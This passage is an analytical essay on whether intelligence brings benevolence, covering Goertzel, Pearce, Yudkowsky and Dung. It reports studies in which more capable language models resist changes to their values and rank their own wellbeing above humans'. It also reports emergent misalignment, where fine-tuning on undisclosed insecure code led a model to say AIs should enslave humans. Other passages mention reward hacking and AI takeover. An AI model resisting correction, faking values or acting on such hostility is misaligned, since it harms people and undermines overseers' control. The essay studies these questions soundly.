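In the 2015 review, Goertzel added a reason to think that the most powerful minds would not preserve their goals. Suppose one AI is willing to build any successor it can think of, while its rival will build only successors that share its goals. The unrestricted AI has more designs to choose from, so it should win a struggle for power. This is a good reason to doubt that all AIs would preserve their goals, but it gives no reason to expect benevolence. The winners would be the AIs most concerned with making powerful successors, much as Hendrycks feared. Goertzel himself thought such a simple contest unlikely.

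### Raising a benevolent machine

Goertzel expected benevolence to come from a good upbringing. He told Muehlhauser he had a strong intuition that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if "raised properly", but he could argue only that this was plausible. He said that for both him and Muehlhauser, "reason is far weaker than intuition".

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) described what such an upbringing might involve in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They called an AI friendly if it promotes human joy and growth and respects people's freedom to choose. In an earlier essay, Goertzel had openly acknowledged that such values were his own, explaining that he called a force "positive" if it was "in accordance with Ben Goertzel's value system".

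Goertzel and Pitt wrote that nobody can guarantee a friendly AGI, and they aimed to improve the odds of one. They described Waser as believing that friendliness is essentially inevitable and Hugo de Garis, another AGI researcher, as believing that it is essentially impossible.

Several of their nine proposals concern how to build and teach an AGI. It should be able to understand ethics in several ways, from sharing other people's feelings to reasoning about principles. Its teachers should fit their lessons to its stage of development, because an AGI that hasn't learned to share with its peers will learn little from being taught about justice. They should also follow their own principles in front of it. The AGI should have a stable hierarchy of goals, and in its early stages it should improve itself slowly, with people closely involved. It should belong to a community of AGIs that can correct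 a member that goes wrong, although this would fail if one member suddenly became much more powerful than the rest.

The other proposals are about society. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to connect AGI closely with the "Global Brain", the network of people, computers and the Internet. They wanted people with opposed views to work out values they could all accept, and researchers to develop the theory of AGI ethics alongside AGI itself. They also wanted AGI soon, before there is enough technical infrastructure for people with little interest in ethics to build it quickly by brute force.

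Most of this would be unnecessary if intelligence brought benevolence by itself. Goertzel and Pitt even suggested that greater intelligence could make a mind less ethical. People with great power and no oversight often abuse their power, and a person who could outwit the rest of humanity might drop ethics and follow their own wants. They therefore advised against copying human motivation closely and preferred explicit top goals that would govern much, but not all, of what the machine does.

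This advice fits awkwardly with Goertzel's claim about stupid goals. If designers can make a friendly goal stable, someone could presumably do the same for a pointless one, and if real systems drift away from the goals people give them, friendly goals are also at risk. Goertzel needed a reason why friendly goals would last longer. The paper contains a hint of one in its point that a goal is harder to remove when it is tied to many other concepts in the machine's mind. Caring about people involves far more of what a mind knows than caring about paperclips does, so it might be harder to dislodge. But Goertzel and Pitt didn't make this argument, and a paperclip maximizer would also need to learn a great deal about the world.

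### Letting values change

By 2015 Goertzel agreed with more of Bostrom's case than his tone suggested. In his review he accepted that a human-level AGI with friendly goals, if left free to rewrite itself, would probably stop pursuing those goals. He partly agreed that its new goals would have little in common with human values. He mostly rejected the conclusion that humanity would then die out. He suggested that such minds might go elsewhere and leave us alone, which would still fall short of benevolence.

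He set out a more hopeful view, in the form of two theses, in another 2015 essay on the IEET website. The *value learning thesis* concerns an AGI that is still approaching human-level intelligence and has little computing power beyond what it needs to do as people ask. Goertzel thought that if people taught it human values consistently and thoroughly, through real interaction, it would very probably come to act on those values sincerely. He reasoned that human values are so complicated that it would be easier for a system with limited resources to hold them than to fake them, just as it is easier to be honest than to keep up a web of lies.

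This argument uses Yudkowsky's own point about how complicated human values are against him. But it depends on the machine having limited computing power. A superintelligence might find faking them easy, and an AGI that is sincere at the human level could change later.

Goertzel's *value evolution thesis* is about how an AGI's values would change as it improves itself. He compared an AGI that has human values and improves itself cautiously with a population of humans who share those values and enhance their own brains just as cautiously. He argued that both would lead to much the same range of future minds, provided the values include the belief that a mind can be the same mind in a brain or a computer. He expected those minds to have values radically different from ours, and this didn't worry him. Each change might look acceptable to the mind that made it, while the final result would seem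 outrageous to its distant ancestors, much as modern life might to a caveman.

Even if all this is true, it may not be reassuring, because matching what enhanced humans would become is good only if they would become something good. Goertzel also suspected that nearly all superintelligent minds would converge on a few universal values, such as "Joy, Growth and Choice", but he warned that these values were so abstract that they probably covered value systems we would find abhorrent.

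He described both theses as vaguely stated and very weakly justified. A follow-up post, *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), tried to make them concrete for OpenCog, which was still partly built. In the later journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, Goertzel still called them far from proven, but argued that they were more solid than Bostrom's theses and more relevant to the real future of AGI. They are more relevant because they concern machines that people might build and teach, but it is doubtful that they are more solid, since Bostrom's orthogonality thesis claims only that something is possible.

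In 2025 Goertzel returned to the subject in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He granted that in theory an arbitrarily intelligent mind could have an arbitrarily stupid value system, but argued that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and humans extend their compassion further than most other mammals. He added that large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, already show some of this connection, because people can shape their behaviour through training.

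The comparison with mammals has the same weakness as Waser's appeal to human sociability. Mammals nurse their young and many live in groups, which could explain their warmth without reference to intelligence. Octopuses are also clever, and most live alone. The point about training works against Goertzel, because if trainers can give equally capable models different values, capability doesn't determine their values.

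He still offered no guarantee, and ended by urging people to raise their "AGI mind children" well. A reader replied under the essay that Goertzel had misdescribed the book, since Yudkowsky and Soares had not called beneficial AGI impossible. Their claim was about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques, in which developers train a neural network instead of designing it piece by piece. This narrows the dispute, since Goertzel also wanted a different design, and his team was building a system called Hyperon partly because he thought language models lacked the architecture for human-level AGI.

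### Evidence from language models

Language models allow at least a rough test of the interdependency thesis, because they differ widely in ability and researchers can ask them what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, including Hendrycks, repeatedly asked many models to choose between two possible states of the world, drawn from a set of 500. They then checked whether a single scale of value could account for each model's choices.

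More capable models had more consistent preferences. The largest ones preferred A to B, B to C and C to A less than 1% of the time. The preferences of capable models also resembled each other more, as one would expect if goals depend on intelligence. But the same trend counts against Goertzel's doubts about optimizers, because a single set of goals describes the more capable models better. These models were also more opposed to future changes in their values, as Muehlhauser would have predicted.

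The values were not reliably kind. The researchers calculated from the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. One shouldn't read too much into these figures, since the models had to pick one option even when they might have been indifferent, and an answer to a hypothetical question is not an action. The convergence may also come from training rather than intelligence, because developers train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways.

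Jan Betley and colleagues changed a model's values directly in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In the version that *Nature* published in 2026, the rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a more capable model.

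The trained model could still hold a coherent conversation, so its ability had not stopped its values from changing. This counts against the idea that capability alone keeps a mind benevolent. It fits Goertzel's emphasis on upbringing much better, because narrow training in bad behaviour changed how the model behaved in general, and the effects of good training might spread in the same way.

Neither experiment tested a superintelligence or a model free to rewrite its own goals, so neither can show whether such a mind would keep a pointless goal or outgrow it. Goertzel could also reply that language models are the wrong kind of system to test, but then he could no longer cite them as evidence that intelligence and values go together.

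## David Pearce: a mind that fully understood suffering would prevent it

Pearce's argument starts from the claim that someone can know that another person is in pain without knowing what the pain is like. He thought this was a gap in their knowledge of the world. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he granted that the idea of a malevolent or indifferent superintelligence isn't obviously incoherent. Some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but on Pearce's view they still don't know what that suffering is like.

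He spread the argument over several parts of the essay. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Experiences such as pain are part of the natural world.
2. A mind that cannot grasp them is therefore ignorant of real facts, however well it plans.
3. To grasp another's agony fully is to feel it as the sufferer feels it.
4. Anyone who feels agony in that way is moved to end it.
5. A full-spectrum superintelligence would grasp everyone's agony fully, so it would try to end it and could not be callous.

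Pearce assumed that every mental state is identical with some physical state. If so, the way a pain feels is as much a feature of the world as the mass of an electron. He used bats to show how someone could miss such a fact. A scientist could learn all the mechanics of echolocation and still have no idea what it is like to navigate by it.

He also thought that anyone who feels agony knows from the feeling itself that it matters. A person whose hand is in a fire pulls it out without first working out a theory of ethics. Pearce suggested that a full-spectrum superintelligence might act as directly to stop all the suffering within its reach.

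### Feeling someone else's pain

Pearce's model for full understanding was mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people who see someone else being touched feel the touch on their own body. According to Pearce, a person with the condition who watches you cut yourself may feel pain as sharp as yours. He thought this made deliberate cruelty practically impossible. A full-spectrum superintelligence would have a version of this ability that covered every kind of experience.

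Most people don't feel others' pain in this way, and Pearce blamed an illusion that evolution gave us. Each of us seems to be at the centre of the world because we see and hear everything from our own body. The illusion helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but nothing in physics makes one creature's pain more real than another's. Pearce thought nearly everyone has this illusion, and that by the standards of later minds "perhaps we're all quasi-sociopaths".

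This explains less than Pearce hoped. Parents who put their own children first usually do so because they care more about them, not because they believe other children's pain is less real. Correcting a false belief about the world would not change that preference.

Posting on the forum LessWrong as davidpearce, Pearce told a commenter who enjoyed killing insects that the pleasure came from opioids in the commenter's own brain. He said it misrepresented what was happening to the insects, because there is nothing enjoyable about panic. He compared it to an electrode that makes everything seem funny, even one's own child drowning. This argument lets Pearce say that a sadist is mistaken, but it doesn't cover someone who represents the victim's panic accurately and feels nothing about it.

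### Enhanced humans and digital computers

Pearce expected full-spectrum superintelligence to descend from humans who edit their own genes. Changing embryos would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to produce it, but adults who rewrote their own genes could get there much faster. In his example, someone adds an extra copy of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor in the brain, because mice with extra copies learn better. Those mice also seem to be more sensitive to pain, so the person adds a variant of the SCN9A gene that dulls pain. Ordinary AI software helps work out the combinations, and each gain in intelligence makes the next edit easier.

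He thought humanity had strong reasons to do this, because unaltered humans with modern weapons threaten sentient life more than runaway AI does. Dosing everyone with oxytocin, a hormone linked to trust, would not be enough, because it can strengthen loyalty to one's own group and make people less friendly to outsiders. He wanted minds with both great empathy and great reasoning ability. He admitted that any biological remedy would come too late for billions of people and animals.

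Pearce did not think a digital computer could become such a mind, because of the binding problem. The brain handles colour, shape and movement in different places, yet a person sees a single red ball rolling past. Brain damage can break this unity, as in simultanagnosia, where people can see only one object at a time. Pearce argued that a computer is a collection of separate operations with no single subject to experience them together. He wrote that 1.3 billion Chinese people would never become one mind, however closely they connected their minds. He was drawn to the idea that the basic stuff of the world has traces of experience, but thought a collection of such traces would not by itself be a mind.

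The same reasoning seems to apply to brain cells, which are also separate units exchanging signals, and Pearce accepted this. He conjectured that brains unify experience through quantum coherence, in which many parts of a system share one physical state, but acknowledged that few AI researchers would agree. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that such states last only about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a brain, which most people consider far too short to be useful. Pearce proposed that experience consists of an extremely rapid series of these states, and said that future experiments could prove him wrong.

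His claim about computers therefore depends on an unconfirmed conjecture about brains. If brains bind experience in a more ordinary way, computers might be able to do it too. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote more cautiously that it was probably safest to be agnostic about whether machines would ever match the human ability to read minds.

### Whose good such a mind would serve

The superintelligence Pearce described would care about every being that can feel. It would no more favor humans than a godlike mind would promote "Aryan-friendliness". He found it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want humans, whom he called "omnivorous killer apes", to keep existing in their present form. It might turn a person into a "blissful smart angel", but it would not wantonly hurt anyone.

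It might also convert all the matter it could reach into utilitronium, a hypothetical substance that produces as much bliss as possible. Pearce thought that classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, seem committed to this. He wrote in his LessWrong comments that if he expected a sudden explosion of machine intelligence and didn't want to become utilitronium, he might regard utilitarian AI researchers as a severe existential risk.

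A mind concerned only with suffering could also be dangerous, because painlessly ending all life would end suffering. Pearce wrote that idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, meaning compassionate people who put preventing suffering above everything else. A superintelligence that felt all the world's pain would have the same motive and far more power to act on it, unless the joys it also felt outweighed the pain. So even if Pearce's argument succeeds, someone who wants humanity to survive still has reason to worry.

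### The exchange on LessWrong

In 2013 Pearce argued with Yudkowsky and others in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ* (Muehlhauser and crazy88, 2013), an introduction to theories of rational choice. One of the FAQ's examples was Jane, who chooses a burger. Pearce objected that Jane was irrational, because the cow's preference not to be harmed was much stronger than her preference for a burger. He compared her to someone who keeps drinking despite a stronger preference not to have a hangover tomorrow. In both cases, he thought, the weaker preference wins only because it is more vivid.

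The obvious difference is that the drinker will have the hangover himself. Pearce thought this mattered less than people suppose, because he shared Parfit's doubts about whether a person today and a person tomorrow are the same self. But a commenter on the *Decision Theory FAQ* replied that rationality on LessWrong meant believing true things and getting what you want, and that neither settles what you should want.

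In discussing the paperclip maximizer, Pearce pictured a fanatic whose brain someone had trained to treasure paperclips, perhaps with electrodes in its pleasure centres. Yudkowsky replied that his machine need not feel pleasure or pain. It only has to answer factual questions, such as which plan would produce the most paperclips, and someone can then connect its answers to machinery that carries out the plan. As with Armstrong's oracle, a critic of this argument would have to explain why no superintelligence could know the answers.

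Pearce asked how such a machine could discover agony and leave its goals unchanged. Anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture, he wrote, "simply hasn't understood it". Another commenter retorted that anyone who doesn't want to maximize paperclips hasn't understood their appeal.

Building on the joke, Yudkowsky argued that the machine could model exactly what happens in Pearce's brain when he is happy. It could predict everything he would do, including how much he would want happiness and why he would write papers about it. It would lack only the circuits that make happiness motivating in Pearce. If that counts as a lack of knowledge, then Pearce also lacks knowledge of what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximizer, because otherwise he would feel compelled to make paperclips.

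Pearce told another commenter that he was still mulling over a reply. He doubted that anything could feel valuable without some connection to pleasure or pain. But when he tried to imagine how a mind that felt both bliss and an unrelated "clippiness" would choose between them, he stopped and wrote, "OK, I'm floundering here".

Yudkowsky had read Pearce as a teenager and agreed with him that happiness must motivate any mind that understood it, but he gave up that view in 2003. He now thought that happiness seems compelling because the feeling is how a human brain represents its own motivation, and that when people imagine another mind understanding happiness, they imagine it having the same motivation.

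The commenter Kawoomba pointed out that if the machine simulates suffering people in enough detail, part of it may actually suffer. Yudkowsky thought this quite likely. But the suffering would affect what the machine does only if the simulation were connected to the part that chooses its actions. Pearce could reply that the machine as a whole has felt nothing because it has no unified experience. That would save his claim about full understanding, but it wouldn't stop the machine from making paperclips.

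In a related discussion, a critic said that no argument starting from arbitrary premises would persuade a paperclip maximizer to care about pain. Pearce replied by distinguishing biological minds, which have a scale running from pain to pleasure, from hypothetical paperclip maximizers. He thought there was a strong case that rational minds of the biological kind would tend to abolish suffering, provided that human compassion does not shrink. He struggled with the idea of a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, but agreed that if one is feasible, the orthogonality thesis is most likely true.

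The critic then turned to the biological minds, and expected those that favour themselves to gather more resources than impartial ones. Pearce's account of evolution supports this objection, since he thought seeing the world impartially would have put our ancestors at a disadvantage. It may also put advanced minds at a disadvantage if they compete. Pearce answered that the growth of science has partly corrected many biases that evolution gave us, and he expected this to continue. But correcting a bias doesn't stop rivals from gaining an advantage by keeping it. Pearce also conceded that a greater ability to take others' perspectives doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. For example, people had become more concerned about animals while factory farming kept growing.

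### From understanding to caring

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Psychopathy generally impairs affective empathy much more than cognitive empathy. Autistic people tend to have more trouble with cognitive empathy but often care a great deal once they know someone is upset. Pearce called narrow, rule-following intelligence "autistic" and described the paperclip maximizer that way too, but the psychopath is a closer comparison.

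Pearce accepted that psychopaths can often predict people better than those people can predict themselves. He replied that psychopaths still don't fully understand their victims, because they don't feel the victims' pain as their own. If they did, hurting someone else would be like hurting themselves.

Even if this is right about psychopaths, a person who feels your burn as their own has a reason to stop the feeling, which they can do by helping you or by looking away, and looking away is often easier. Pearce might say that a full-spectrum superintelligence would know that your pain continues when it isn't looking. But it would then be acting on knowledge of a pain it no longer feels, and Pearce argued that understanding leads to action because the mind does feel the pain.

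A single brain can also have a feeling without the motivation that usually accompanies it. Pearce told Yudkowsky that disabling the dopamine system while delivering opioids to two small regions of the brain can produce bliss without desire. Agony may differ from pleasure in this respect, but some people with brain damage report feeling pain without minding it. Pearce could reasonably define agony to exclude pain that people don't mind. But a motive to end the pain would then be part of what he means by agony, and it would still be an open question whether an alien mind could represent that state accurately without having the motive itself.

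The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) examined a similar argument from moral philosophy: if there are objective moral truths that a mind can discover, a superintelligence would discover them, and if moral internalism is also true, discovering them would motivate it to act on them. Dung noted that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the nature of ethics favoured moral realism, the view that such truths exist, and about 41% favoured internalism. If the two views were independent, roughly 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because realists are, in Dung's view, more likely than others to reject internalism.

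Dung assumed a strong form of internalism for the sake of argument and still found that the conclusion didn't follow. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and have no wish to follow it. Internalists don't deny that such a person could exist. They say that the professor, however intelligent, isn't making genuine moral judgments, because a genuine one would come with some motivation. In the same way, a superintelligence could declare that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies only that its declaration was not a sincere moral judgment, which Dung called "not comforting."

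Pearce's argument differs from the one Dung criticised because Pearce thought the feeling itself motivates a mind, whatever that mind judges to be right. He said that someone who denies objective moral truths could accept his account of understanding. But Dung's reply still applies. If every mind that remains unmoved by agony counts as not having fully understood it, Pearce's claim is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about which minds can exist or what they will do. Waser's definition of "wisdom" had the same problem.

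Pearce can avoid this by defining full understanding without mentioning motivation, as he sometimes did when he said that it means having an experience that faithfully matches the other person's. It is then an open question, at least for brains like ours, whether people who share others' feelings more accurately treat them better. They may well do so, which would support his hopes for enhanced humans, who would inherit a brain in which pain already motivates action. But it would be much weaker evidence about a machine built on other principles.

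Peter Railton, another philosopher whom Dung discussed, made a more modest suggestion that doesn't depend on definitions. Learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, he proposed, so that a system couldn't easily lose one without damaging the other. Dung answered that a mind can be good at moral reasoning without having moral goals. That is true, but Railton's suggestion is about how minds learn, so only evidence can settle it. Dung's own evidence was that developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, including a video game score that it collects by going round in circles. He left open whether this would hold for a system able to do many complex real-world tasks.

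### Power without feeling

Pearce listed six requirements for full-spectrum superintelligence. Only one was the logical and mathematical skill that IQ tests measure. The others included a unified self, an ability to see things from other points of view, and a way of telling what matters from what doesn't. Pearce warned that a mind could fail most of these and still be dangerous, because an unfeeling machine might fill the universe with bliss or misery without understanding what it was doing.

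But he argued that such a machine would be weaker than people fear, because without feelings of its own it could not understand why humans act as they do. It might have to predict them by calculating the behaviour of their atoms, which would take longer than the age of the universe. He concluded that a rogue machine would be vulnerable to human cunning. This part of Pearce's case bears most directly on Bostrom's, since it is about what a mind without feeling could achieve, whatever we call it.

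But many ways of predicting people require neither shared feelings nor atomic physics. Pearce accepted that statistics can predict much of human behaviour, though not perfectly, and his view of psychopaths implies that someone can manipulate people without sharing their feelings. Language models have made his position harder to defend. They can follow hints, explain jokes and guess what people want, and on Pearce's theory they do this without any unified experience. If he is right that they feel nothing, much of the social skill he thought would protect us doesn't require feeling.

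The same issue came up in 2019 on the website Qualia Computing, which had reposted part of the essay as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*. G Gordon Worley III objected that humans feel empathy because they understand others using the same mental machinery with which they understand themselves, and that an AI might model people in some other way and never feel empathy. The site's author, who writes as algekalipso, replied that a mind can be powerful without having full-spectrum intelligence. He agreed that an AI without consciousness could take over the world, but said it could never explore the varieties of experience. He added that the argument was no reason to stop worrying about such machines. If digital computers cannot have unified experience, as Pearce believed, then no AI that runs on them can be full-spectrum, and Pearce's reason for expecting benevolence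 does not apply to them.
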